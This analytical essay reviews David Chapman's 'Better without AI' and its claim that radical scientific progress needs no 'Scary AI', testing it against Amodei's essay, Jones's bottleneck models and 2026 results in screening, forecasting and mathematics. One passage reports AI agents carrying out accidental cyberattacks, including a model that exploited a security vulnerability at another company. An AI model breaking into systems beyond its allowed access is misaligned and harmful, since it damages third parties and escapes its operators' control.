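# David Chapman's case for radical progress without "Scary AI"

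## The book and what Chapman means by "Scary AI"

*Better without AI* is a book on the dangers of artificial intelligence by David Chapman, a writer who trained as an AI researcher. He published it free online in 2023. Most of the book concerns harm, but the fourth chapter considers an altruistic reason for building more powerful AI: it might speed up technological progress, especially in medicine. Chapman wants faster progress, but he thinks it may be possible without the kind of AI that frightens people, which he calls "Scary AI".

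Chapman worked at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s. According to a Nautilus interview with him, *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can’t Dance* (2016), he was the first researcher there to apply computational complexity theory (the mathematics of how much work a problem demands) to robot planning, and he proved that no feasible general method could let a machine plan for every contingency. He and a colleague, Phil Agre, then built programs that acted without the usual formal reasoning. Chapman recalled in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that several researchers had independently concluded in 1985 that activity does not need plans. His doctoral thesis, *Vision, Instruction, and Action* (1990), described Sonja, a system that acted on what it saw and could run on its own or take instructions from a human advisor. In the 2016 interview, he was much less critical of deep learning, the training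 of large neural networks on data, than he was seven years later. He credited it with spectacular successes, pointed out that it needs enormous amounts of data where a person often learns from one example, and looked forward to finding out its limits.

The book appeared in the first months of public excitement about ChatGPT. By the start of June 2023, the security technologist Bruce Schneier was recommending Chapman on "scary AI" in a blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023). The main text has an introduction and five chapters. Chapman first asks what the Scary kind of AI is, and in chapter two, "Apocalypse now", he turns to harm from AI that already exists. In chapter three he urges readers to end digital surveillance, mandate secure computer systems, mistrust machine learning, investigate AI's dangers with neglected science and engineering, resist ideologies that algorithms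 spread, recognise that AI is probably net harmful, and give it a bad public image. He calls chapter four "Technological transformation without Scary AI" in the introduction, but "Radical progress without Scary AI" on the chapter's opening page. Chapter five is about the futures people would like. A more technical companion text, "Gradient Dissent", covers the defects of neural networks.

In *Better without AI*, Chapman is most concerned with what he calls "moderate apocalypses", disasters that stop short of human extinction but could reach the scale of history's worst wars and oppressions. In his central example, AI systems that nobody understands make major social and cultural decisions. People can no longer make sense of what is happening and become helpless, or they revolt against the machines and wreck systems they need to survive.

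Chapman places these dangers between the concerns of two existing fields. In the introduction, he describes AI ethics as being about states and corporations using current AI to categorise people unfairly, especially along old lines of discrimination, and AI safety as being about hypothetical future technology that could kill everyone. He thinks it is a mistake to dismiss either, but claims that the disasters he writes about are worse than those in AI ethics and more likely than those in AI safety. Both descriptions are rough, but they explain why the book spends little time on extinction even though it often uses the word "apocalypse".

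### Five candidates for the Scary kind

Narrow AI is a system built for one technical task or a small family of tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, uses the chess program *Deep Blue* as its standard example, since it beat humans at chess and could do nothing else. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind ChatGPT, can attempt many kinds of task. An autonomous agent pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for lay readers, describes it as a mind much more intelligent than any human.

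Chapman uses "Scary AI" to mean the "qualitatively different future form" of AI that figures in most apocalyptic scenarios, a less definite idea than the powerful autonomous AI that readers often take it to mean. This description comes from a summary in the episode notes on Chartable, a podcast directory, for the audiobook that Matt Arnold narrates with Chapman's permission. Chapman complains that no one can explain clearly what would make this future AI exceptionally dangerous in a way that current AI is not. He thinks this confusion draws attention away from existing and near-future technology, and from ways of forestalling its risks. He then goes through the properties that people usually offer as an explanation.

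Chapman objects that writers on AI risk assume superintelligence would bring great power, but rarely examine which powers it would bring or how. They tend to argue that humans are more powerful than chimpanzees because they are cleverer, so something cleverer than humans would be more powerful still. Chapman answers that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. The technologies that made the difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, with no rise in innate intelligence.

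That answer is a good argument against the idea that intelligence by itself leads to power, but a weaker reason not to worry about AI. Chimpanzees have had just as long and have accumulated nothing comparable, so some difference in ability was presumably necessary, even if it was not sufficient. An AI system trained on the written record also starts with the culture humans have accumulated, so the long human delay is a poor guide to how long a machine would take.

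The supposed danger of mind-like AI lies in some special mental feature, such as self-awareness. According to the summary on Chartable, Chapman holds that we have no coherent understanding of what this feature is or what it contributes to intelligent action. He suggests treating mental characteristics as in the eye of the beholder, and so mostly irrelevant to risk. This seems right as far as it goes, since a program that empties a bank account does much the same harm whether or not it is aware of doing so.

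Autonomous agents come closest to what people usually mean by "Scary AI", and Chapman argues against sceptics of the danger as much as against those who worry about it. Chapman (2023) notes that most apocalyptic scenarios feature an agent whose goals conflict with human ones, and that many people reject the worry because they think machines cannot have real goals. He replies that agency is a nebulous notion, and that the risk seems to remain even without "real" agency. He adds that human-like agency is not the only dangerous kind, and that people who look only for it may miss AI doing agent-like harm in inhuman ways. The book's main example is the recommender system, the software that picks what a person sees next online. Chapman thinks such systems have created viral ideologies that nobody intended. He is also scornful of the theories of motivation used in speculation about autonomous AI,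 which he finds simplistic and thinks people confuse with theories of ethics. He says systems built on these ideas would be "monsters".

Many people call the future threat "artificial general intelligence". In the summary on Chartable, Chapman says all three words are misleading when one is trying to understand risks. This is most plausible for "general", because a system that could do one thing, such as breaking into computers, far better than any defender would be dangerous even if it did other things badly.

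The last candidate is transformative AI, meaning AI that would radically accelerate technological development. Chapman accepts that it might be extremely good or extremely bad, but he objects that nobody has a good explanation of how either would come about. That makes it hard to predict which it would be, when it would happen, or whether it will happen at all. The idea rests on unstated assumptions about what intelligence does for science, so it leads into chapter four.

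Chapman still takes the risk of catastrophe seriously. In the notes to Fluidity's *Fear Power, Not Intelligence* (2023), the audiobook episode that closes this part of the book, he calls it futile to ask when "it" will happen, because "it" has no coherent description. He also says a prediction would not be useful, because an AI apocalypse is possible and people should therefore try to avert it.

### Power as the criterion

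Chapman replaces the five candidates with a test based on power. He writes that AI is dangerous when it creates large, unchecked pools of power, and that the danger is the same whether people or machines use them. In his view, superintelligence should worry us only to the extent that it grants superpowers, and the best protection may be to guard against specific harms from specific, plausible powers.

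The test explains some of the odder proposals in chapter three. Chapman wants to end digital surveillance because databases of personal information are a main resource for harmful AI. He wants secure computers because unauthorised access is a key source of power in many doom scenarios, and he thinks it is easy to get. Neither measure depends on deciding whether a machine has goals or predicting when superintelligence will arrive.

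Chapman's test is harder to use as a rule for builders. "Large" and "unchecked" are matters of degree, and a system's power depends on where it is used as well as on its design. The same model may be harmless on an isolated computer and dangerous with the passwords to a hospital network. A laboratory applying the test would have to judge the eventual users and safeguards along with the software, often before either existed.

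### Can a vague label say what not to build?

"Scary AI" can be a vague term when Chapman uses it to diagnose other people's fears. He claims that the fear has no clear object, and defining one would undermine that claim. The vagueness becomes a problem when the phrase appears in the title of a chapter about what to build, because "without Scary AI" has to exclude something. A funder can't use the term to choose between two projects if, as Chapman holds, nobody has explained what it means.

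Chapman could reply by leaving the forbidden class undefined and defining only the permitted one, narrow systems built for technical tasks. That would work as a rule, but a drastic one, since it would forbid every general-purpose model, including many that frighten nobody. It would also depend entirely on the meaning of "narrow", which is also vague. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* counts self-driving car software as narrow, yet that software steers a two-tonne car through traffic without a person directing each step, so a system can be both narrow and autonomous.

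Other writers have tried to set a limit that an inspector could check. Keep The Future Human, a website that argues against building superintelligence, proposes "Tool AI" as the alternative, with caps on computing power to prevent larger systems. A cap is crude, because better methods get more out of the same hardware, but it gives inspectors something to measure, which Scariness does not.

General-purpose models that work as agents make the problem more pressing. By August 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes regularly about new models, considered a model's most important characteristic to be its ability to carry out long sequences of tool use, in which it runs programs, reads the results and decides what to do next. He was also keeping a list of companies whose models had carried out accidental cyberattacks. It included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which had just acknowledged that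 its model Muse Spark "exploited a security vulnerability" at another company.

Some powerful autonomous AI agents are now on sale, but they don't count as "Scary AI" under Chapman's definition, because they already exist and because anyone can explain the danger of software that breaks into other people's computers. Awkwardly, the definition excludes any AI once engineers build it or people come to understand it. The power test handles these agents better. A widely used agent that can get into systems without permission is a clear example of the unauthorised access that Chapman warned about in 2023, and people can restrict it without deciding whether it is Scary.

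### Shutting AI down and building narrow AI

In the introduction, Chapman reports that people have worked out a few dozen reasonably detailed and plausible bad scenarios for AI, and none that leads to a good outcome. He concludes that unless someone can find a specific beneficial path, and gain some confidence in taking it, "we should shut AI down". The count is weak evidence because it reflects what people have chosen to write about, and those who write scenarios have mostly been looking for disasters. But his demand for a specific path does not depend on the count, and it puts the burden of proof on the builders.

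In chapter three he drops even that condition. He says existing and near-future AIs are net harmful, and according to the notes on Chartable, people should shut them down rather than hope they can be made safe. Yet in the same chapter he recommends scientific and engineering work because it can lead to safer technologies. In chapter four he describes narrow systems for particular technical tasks as "probably feasible, useful, and safe" and calls for building them.

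The call for narrow AI fits the introduction fairly well. A tool for a defined technical problem is a good candidate for the "specific beneficial path" that Chapman asks for, and his "probably" is about the right level of confidence. The call fits chapter three poorly if "AI" there means all AI, but better if he mainly means the recommenders and text generators that most people encounter, which he attacks at greatest length.

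Recommenders are still a difficulty for Chapman, because choosing the next video is a narrow task by any ordinary standard, yet he considers the systems that do it a threat to civilisation. (One reader, replying to chavenet's *Moderate apocalypses* (2025), a post on the forum MetaFilter, objected to his counting them as AI at all.) So being narrow does not make a system safe. By the power test, a recommender differs from a program that predicts the strength of an alloy because it gives a few companies influence over what billions of people see, while the alloy program gives nobody much power over anyone. The same test would count against a narrow program for designing poisons.

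"Gradient Dissent" raises a further problem, because many of the narrow systems that scientists find most useful are neural networks. Arnold and Chapman (2024), in the audiobook notes for *Artificial Neurons Considered Harmful, Part 2*, call these networks "unfixably unreliable", as well as expensive, poorly understood, deceptive and data hungry. Chapman would like other methods to replace them, but he is not sure that this would be an improvement in every case. Making text generators reliable would also make them more powerful. In *Fluidity*, Chapman suggests that quite different methods could plausibly cure their defects, and then asks whether that would be good or bad.

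Chapman does allow the use of neural networks under controlled conditions, which makes the companion text consistent with chapter four. Research can supply such conditions. If a network proposes a new compound, a chemist can make and measure it before anyone relies on the proposal, so an error results only in a failed experiment. This safeguard lasts only as long as people keep measuring, and it doesn't protect against harmful compounds that work as predicted, such as nerve agents.

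## Chapman's argument about what limits science

Chapter four of *Better without AI* opens with the altruistic motive for more powerful AI and ends with the social life of scientists. According to the audiobook notes, Chapman suggests that AI "may be unnecessary, or even irrelevant" for faster progress. AI is unnecessary if something else could produce that progress, and irrelevant only if it would not help at all.

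Chapman then suggests that narrow technical AI systems might help research. His doubt about AI's relevance to research must therefore be about more powerful systems.

The third part is about the role of intelligence in science. According to Fluidity's *What Is The Role Of Intelligence In Science?*, the notes to that audiobook episode, Chapman objects that discussions of transformative AI seem to depend on unstated models of "science" and "intelligence", and that it matters if those models are wrong. He doesn't think anyone needs precise definitions of either term. For instance, someone who pictures science as a series of hard puzzles will expect greater intelligence to speed it up much more than someone who pictures it as growing cells, building instruments and waiting for results will.

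In the fourth part, Chapman proposes studying what the most intelligent humans do to learn what a superintelligent AI might do, and studying how the best scientists and technologists work to learn how to accelerate science. The notes link to *We Need a New Science of Progress*, a 2019 Atlantic essay by Patrick Collison and Tyler Cowen. His proposal seems a sensible place to start, but the most intelligent humans are few and can't copy themselves, so studying them would reveal little about what millions of equally able machines could do together.

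The fifth part is titled "Limits to experimental induction", where induction means drawing general conclusions from particular observations. According to the notes, Chapman holds that progress requires experimentation, and that the suggested ways for AI to speed progress by automating experiments "appear mistaken". Few scientists would dispute the first claim. The second is more contentious and probably depends on the proposal. For example, a robot that runs experiments overnight saves labour but doesn't make cells divide faster.

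The rest of the chapter is about people and institutions. According to Fluidity's *Scientific Progress Without AI* (2024), which covers the last three parts, Chapman claims that we already know how to accelerate science dramatically, "by getting out of the way". The notes link to Matt Clancy's review of the evidence that scientific progress is slowing. A slowdown would not by itself show that anyone is obstructing science, because progress would also slow if researchers had made the easy discoveries first.

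Two questions summarize the seventh part: what do exceptional scientists do differently from mediocre ones, and can we train the mediocre ones to do better? So Chapman treats the removal of obstacles as a solved problem and the improvement of scientists as an open one. He is firmer about what will not work in *Upgrade your cargo cult for the win*, a separate essay on his site Meaningness. He writes that mastering methods is not enough for scientific discovery, and that mission statements, structures and procedures are not enough to make an institution effective in an uncertain world.

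The last part is about "scenius", the musician Brian Eno's word for communal genius. Chapman claims that the breakthroughs behind great scientific progress have depended on particular, uncommon social groupings and their practices, and he wants people to encourage these. Why Is This Interesting?'s *The Scenius Edition* reproduces a passage in which Eno explains that he had become convinced that important changes in cultural history came from large numbers of people and circumstances, and that he wanted a word for the intelligence of a whole cultural scene. Chapman's notes link to The Technium's *Scenius, or Communal Genius*, in which the writer Kevin Kelly lists conditions that nurture scenius, including mutual appreciation, where the group applauds risky moves and its members compete as friends, and the rapid exchange of tools and techniques.

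Such scenes are easy to find in hindsight because people remember the ones that succeeded. Others may have been as friendly and exchanged tools in the same way, but produced nothing. Chapman's essay also suggests a limit on what a funder can do, since procedures alone will not create a scenius. Avoiding the break-up of an existing one looks more realistic.

### The argument in steps

The summaries yield an argument that runs roughly as follows. The wording and the order are a reconstruction.

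1. People who expect AI to transform science rely on unexamined models of what intelligence contributes to it.
2. Progress requires experiments, and the suggested ways for AI to speed it up by automating them appear mistaken.
3. So superintelligence would probably not speed science much.
4. Narrow AI can give the useful technical help, and give it safely.
5. Institutions obstruct scientists, and breakthroughs depend on social conditions that people can encourage.
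6. So institutional reform can deliver the acceleration.
7. Therefore people can have radical progress without building Scary AI.

The third step is a stronger claim than any in the summaries. Chapman's complaint that nobody has explained how AI would radically accelerate technology is a reason to be unsure how large the effect would be, but only the premise about experiments is a reason to expect a small one.

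Chapman's conclusion doesn't strictly depend on scepticism about superintelligence. If reform can deliver radical progress, people can have it without Scary AI, even if superintelligence would be faster still. The scepticism matters because it affects how much people would lose by not building superintelligence. Patients would lose little if it would do little for medicine, but if it would bring cures decades earlier, Chapman has to argue that the danger outweighs the lives lost in the meantime. If superintelligence would do little and reform also falls short, radical progress may not be possible either way.

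### How much of research is thinking?

Some arithmetic helps in judging whether superintelligence would speed science much. This is an illustration and not Chapman's own calculation. Suppose that a share *s* of the time in a research project goes on thinking, which includes reading, planning and analysis, and the rest goes on experiments. AI makes the thinking *k* times faster and leaves the experiments alone. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

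1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If thinking takes a fifth of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project runs about 1.22 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 1.25 times as fast, because the other four fifths of the work would still take as long as before. If thinking takes nine tenths of the time, the same AI makes the project about 5.3 times as fast, and the limit is 10 times.

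How much superintelligence would help depends heavily on *s*, which differs between fields. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, contrasts drug discovery and chip-making, where testing requires physical processes, with software, where almost every stage happens on a computer and AI can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times. Chapman's scepticism is therefore much more plausible for a drug trial than for a new algorithm, a difference that a general claim about "science" hides.

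The formula also treats the number of experiments as fixed, although much of the skill in research lies in choosing them. A better scientist may see that one decisive test can replace twenty inconclusive ones, or that old data already contain the answer. In the project where thinking is a fifth of the work and AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the speed-up rises from 1.22 to about 2.4 if better thinking also halves the number of experiments. If it removes nine experiments in ten, the speed-up is 10. An AI that chooses experiments well could therefore speed up research far more than one that only thinks quickly, even in a field where people spend most of their time running experiments.

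### Amodei's case from biology

In 2024, a year after Chapman's book appeared, Dario Amodei tried to supply the missing explanation in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and has worked as a biologist. He borrows from economics to ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and what limits progress on it once intelligence is plentiful. He rejects the view that a very intelligent AI would transform the world within days, since it would still have to build hardware and run experiments. He also rejects the opposite view, that data and social factors limit progress so much that more intelligence would add very little.

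Amodei concedes that a lot holds back progress in biology, and he grants most of what a sceptic would say about experiments. Cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human studies years or decades. Clean data are scarce, and living systems are so complicated that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one part.

Chapman replies that the sceptics imagine AI as a tool for analysing data, whereas he means a "virtual biologist" that does everything biologists do, including inventing methods and designing experiments. It would run the experiments by controlling laboratory robots or telling humans what to do. He then says that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, arguably drive more than half of progress in biology. Many are techniques for measuring living systems or intervening in them precisely, so each makes later experiments more informative.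 He thinks far more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so teams could pursue them in parallel.

He therefore predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some discoveries depend on others and some experiments take several rounds, however much anyone works out beforehand. He expects clinical trials to be less of an obstacle than people think. He thinks much of their slowness comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work, and that a drug with a large effect can get through faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks they could have done it in two months.

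Amodei answers Chapman's complaint by identifying a specific step, the invention of techniques, where better thinking could reduce the time and number of experiments that later work requires. His approach also resembles the study that Chapman recommends, since he starts from how the best biologists have made their discoveries.

Amodei's evidence that intelligence is what biology lacks is weaker, because most of it fits Chapman's account equally well. Amodei observes that the same few people often make several of the major discoveries, and infers that skill matters more than luck. But those people may also have had unusually good colleagues and laboratories, as the idea of scenius suggests. He also observes that scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. That may well be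 a failure of insight. Yet he adds that a lack of support from the scientific community often delays discoveries for many years, and mentions the inventor of mRNA vaccines. More intelligence would not obviously have helped her if funders were unconvinced. Amodei also takes the small budgets of many successful projects as a sign of ingenuity, but Chapman could take them as a sign that funders back the wrong work.

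The size of the effect is also uncertain, and Amodei calls his estimate a guess. If major discoveries account for half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, making those discoveries ten times as often makes total progress 5.5 times as fast. Amodei would reply that most other progress follows from the major discoveries. That is plausible over decades but less so over five years, because laboratories would still need time to learn and use each technique. Running many projects in parallel would also require more laboratories, animals and patients, however many virtual biologists there were.

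Amodei doesn't establish that the work requires a general-purpose system. His proof of principle is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and he admits that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. Chapman could cite it as evidence for his own argument.

### An economic model of AI in research

Benjamin Jones (2025) mathematically models Amodei's question about returns to intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, which his university issued as a working paper the following year (Jones 2026). He divides research into tasks that humans or machines can perform, and asks how fast a laboratory with a fixed budget can make progress. The answer depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and how severe the bottlenecks are.

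A number that Jones calls θ (theta) represents the bottlenecks. It determines how the output of the separate tasks combines into progress. If θ were 1, progress would depend on the ordinary average, and brilliance at one task could make up for weakness at another. When θ is negative the weakest tasks dominate, and zero output on any task means no progress at all. Suppose that machines account for a share *s* of research spending and become *k* times more productive at the tasks they already do. In Jones's model, progress initially speeds up by a factor of

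(1 − *s* + *s* × *k*^(−*b*))^(−1/*b*), where *b* = θ/(θ − 1)

If a laboratory needs every task in fixed proportions, *b* is 1 and this becomes the simple bottleneck formula, with *s* as a share of spending instead of time. With milder bottlenecks the gains are larger, because more output on some tasks can partly make up for scarcity on others. According to official figures, wages are about two thirds of research spending, so Jones often takes *s* as one third. If θ is −1, infinitely productive machines would then make progress 2.25 times as fast, compared with 1.5 times under the simple formula. But the remaining third also covers buildings, materials and instruments. If AI performs only half of these non-labour tasks, infinite intelligence would make progress 1.44 times as fast.

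Jones takes −1 from an earlier study in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. θ was negative in every field and typically about −1. The study compared teams of people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. To support the value, Jones notes that inverting one large matrix for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but his own field, economics, has not advanced at anything like that rate.

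These figures support Chapman's argument as long as AI only gets better at what machines already do, but they count against it once AI takes over tasks from researchers. Jones considers a field where machines already do half the tasks and θ is −1. If extremely capable AI does a quarter of the tasks humans now do, progress can become at most 4 times as fast. If it does 90 per cent of them, the maximum is 225 times. Progress could become ten times as fast if AI did about half of them, but only with infinitely productive machines. If AI did 80 per cent, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now to reach the same speed.

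Breadth therefore matters more than brilliance, which is a difficulty for Chapman's preference for narrow AI, because a narrow system excels at only a small part of the work. Jones gives the example of AlphaFold, which brought a huge gain on one important task but has not, on its own, accelerated drug design very much. A large collection of narrow tools might cover more of the process, but someone would still have to choose the questions and connect the results. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat human judgement as indispensable for inferring explanations, understanding context and weighing trade-offs, particularly where data are sparse. If they are right, narrow tools will help but won't produce radical progress by themselves, and most of the acceleration will have to come from reform.

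The model is also a problem for Amodei. Jones concludes that when θ is −1, a data centre full of geniuses does not make progress ten times as fast if researchers can do at most half of their tasks on computers. Amodei's virtual biologist could get round this by directing robots, though slow-growing cells would remain a bottleneck. A second averaging takes place outside the laboratory, because people need many organs to work at once. A cure for one disease therefore adds only a little to life expectancy while other diseases remain. Jones's multiples describe the initial jump, which may fade if discoveries get harder to make as a field advances.

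An effect far smaller than Amodei predicts can still be important. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year would give people about 50 times today's standard of living after 150 years. A speed-up of 1.2 or 1.5 times is a good reason to want useful AI in research, though it gives little reason to expect a transformed world within ten years.

Another economist, Charles Jones (2026), argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that AI can cause harm before it produces large economic gains, a conclusion that suits Chapman better. Large gains require AI to automate the vast majority of the weak links in a process, but damaging one link may be enough to cause harm. An AI superhuman only at programming could help a criminal break into a bank or a virology laboratory long before any AI could speed up every stage of medical research.

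### Reform has a ceiling too

The bottleneck arithmetic also applies to Chapman's remedy. Suppose, again only for illustration, that thinking takes 20 per cent of a project's time, experiments 50 per cent, and waiting for grants and permissions 30 per cent. Eliminating the waiting would make the project about 1.43 times as fast, which is a bigger gain than infinitely fast thinking could bring, but not a dramatic one. For "getting out of the way" to accelerate science dramatically, the obstruction must either take up far more of the time than this or do its main damage by steering scientists towards the wrong projects.

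Chapman's argument is more promising when it concerns how institutions distort the choice of projects. When a committee prefers safe proposals, the field loses the discoveries that riskier projects might have made, as well as the weeks spent on forms. Better institutions, or a good scenius, might lead people to choose better experiments, which is the same gain Amodei hopes to get from AI.

Reform and AI would also strengthen each other. Removing the waiting from the imaginary project raises thinking's share of the time from 20 to 29 per cent, so faster thinking makes a bigger difference. Without reform, some of the benefit of AI may never reach science as a whole. *How AI could slow scientific progress* argues that gains for individual scientists need not add up to gains for science, because science is a complex system and does not behave like a market. If funders reward the number of papers,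 for example, scientists may use AI to write more papers while important experiments remain unfunded.

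## What the evidence shows about AI and research institutions

Chapman suggests that powerful AI may be irrelevant to scientific progress, that narrow technical systems can help safely, and that science would speed up dramatically if institutions stopped obstructing it. When he published these claims in 2023, there was little evidence to test them against. By late 2026 there was plenty of evidence about AI, but still very little about institutions.

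### Narrow systems in screening and forecasting

The best-controlled evidence for narrow AI comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the other group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two readers and helped them spot cancers. Radiologists with the software found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent without it. Radiologists in both groups correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of the women without cancer.

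The trial's main purpose was to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference of about 11 cancers between two groups of about 53,000 women each. That could easily be chance, because the plausible range runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 per cent more, so the trial shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, but not that it is better. The saving in labour is larger, at 44 per cent of the radiologists' reading workload in earlier results from the same trial, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

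The trial is good support for Chapman's claim that narrow systems can be useful and safe, at least where specialists check the output. It provides little evidence about scientific discovery, because screening applies existing medical knowledge. The timetable does illustrate his point about experiments, though. Researchers enrolled the first women in April 2021 and published these results in January 2026, partly because interval cancers can take two years to appear, a delay that better software would not have shortened.

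Google DeepMind's hurricane model has passed a different kind of test, forecasting storms before anyone knew the outcome. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) compared forecasts from the 2026 season up to early September. DeepMind's model had predicted storm paths better than any other publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. It had also beaten the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30 per cent at five days. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, Meszaros (2026) reported that in October the model correctly forecast from the start that Hurricane Isaias would head for the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models at first pointed to southeastern Louisiana. The company's own announcement, *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (Google DeepMind, 2026), says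 the model gives an extra day of warning.

A season has few storms, so the exact margin may not last, but the model also did well in 2025. Not every narrow system built to forecast hurricanes has been as successful. After Isaias, Lowry (2026) warned in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* against treating AI hurricane models as interchangeable.

Both the screening software and the hurricane model are neural networks, the technology that Chapman's companion text calls unfixably unreliable. They work well anyway because people can measure their errors and know when to rely on them. But accurate prediction does not necessarily bring understanding. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes a model trained on ten million simulated solar systems that predicted planets' orbits accurately without acquiring any representation of gravity.

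Some narrow AI systems have contributed to research. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes programs from Krenn's group that design physics experiments, including ways of producing complex quantum entanglement that no physicist had found. Laboratories have carried out many such designs. Physicists usually needed weeks to understand why a design worked, so the group wrote another program, Theseus, which represents experiments as simplified graphs that people can usually understand at once. Theseus is probably the closest existing match to the AI that Chapman recommends, because it does one technical job, a laboratory can check its results, and its makers built it to be understood.

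### Mathematics and theoretical physics

The strongest evidence against Chapman comes from fields that need no laboratory. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the withdrawals were due to a sign error. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. That would be a low success rate for a mathematician who picks her problems, but it is an enormous output for a machine working through a list it was given.

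A day earlier, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) had refuted two standard assumptions of theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. Computer scientists had assumed that, for an input of size *n*, no method could solve the first in substantially fewer than about *n*² steps or the second in substantially fewer than about *n*³, and had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems are hard too. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof that both assumptions are false, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

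The practical gain is tiny. The exponents fall from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, even on the generous assumption that the new method adds no overhead. The result matters for theory, because researchers now have to re-examine every argument that relied on the old assumptions.

In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), the physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel describes challenging AI companies to solve a problem from his former field. He wanted a test that did not depend on a lucky idea, so he chose a problem that was hard because of the amount of calculation it required. The problem concerned a simplified theory of particle physics, in which each additional "loop" makes a prediction more precise and much harder to compute. Anthropic's model Claude completed the nine-loop calculation within about a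 month of the challenge.

These results are hard to reconcile with the suggestion that AI may be irrelevant to progress. They come from general-purpose models, so Chapman can't count them as successes for narrow AI either. His best defence is that his scepticism rests on the need for experiments, which pure mathematics doesn't require. That would preserve his argument about medicine, his main example of the progress people want, but he would have to drop the general claim about science and technology, since new algorithms are technology too.

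The mathematical results also show a safer way to use powerful models. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 per cent of OpenAI's manuscripts came with code that a proof-checking program can verify. Because this narrow program can check the proof, a mathematician does not have to trust the general-purpose model that wrote it, though she still has to confirm that the proof establishes the theorem she cares about.

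It is harder to check whether a question is worth pursuing. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz reports that he let Claude look for problems that suited its abilities, and it found that the calculations he was working on also turned up in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. He says these connections were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, and that they improved when he brought in experts who knew what researchers in their fields wanted to find out. This is one scientist's experience, published by the company that makes Claude, but it fits the view that human judgement remains important after calculation becomes easy.

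### Ideas that wait for a laboratory

In at least one case in biology, AI has done the thinking part of research quickly. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, he described the problem to the company's AI agent Co-Scientist in 2024, before his team had published the answer. Within two days it returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first was the team's own, that some superbugs take tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species.

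The case supports Amodei's argument that better thinking can save years in biology, since Penadés could have started with the right idea. It does not show that the work would have taken two days, because the laboratory's experiments established the answer, and a team that started with five ranked guesses would still have had to test them. The developer also chose this case to publicise.

In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and said they put most of that time back into research. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

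Someone who does 40 hours' work in 33 is working about 1.2 times as fast. This is useful but modest, and close to what the simple bottleneck formula gives when AI speeds up only a small part of a project. The estimate depends on the scientists' own impressions. The study's researchers recruited these scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, as Peter Hall (2026) points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Many of the study's researchers work for Google.

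The growing backlog is more informative, because we would expect it if AI speeds up thinking but not testing. About 44 per cent of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as physical experiments and data collection. Of those who save time with AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Hall also quotes the Stanford scientist James Zou, who says that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder.

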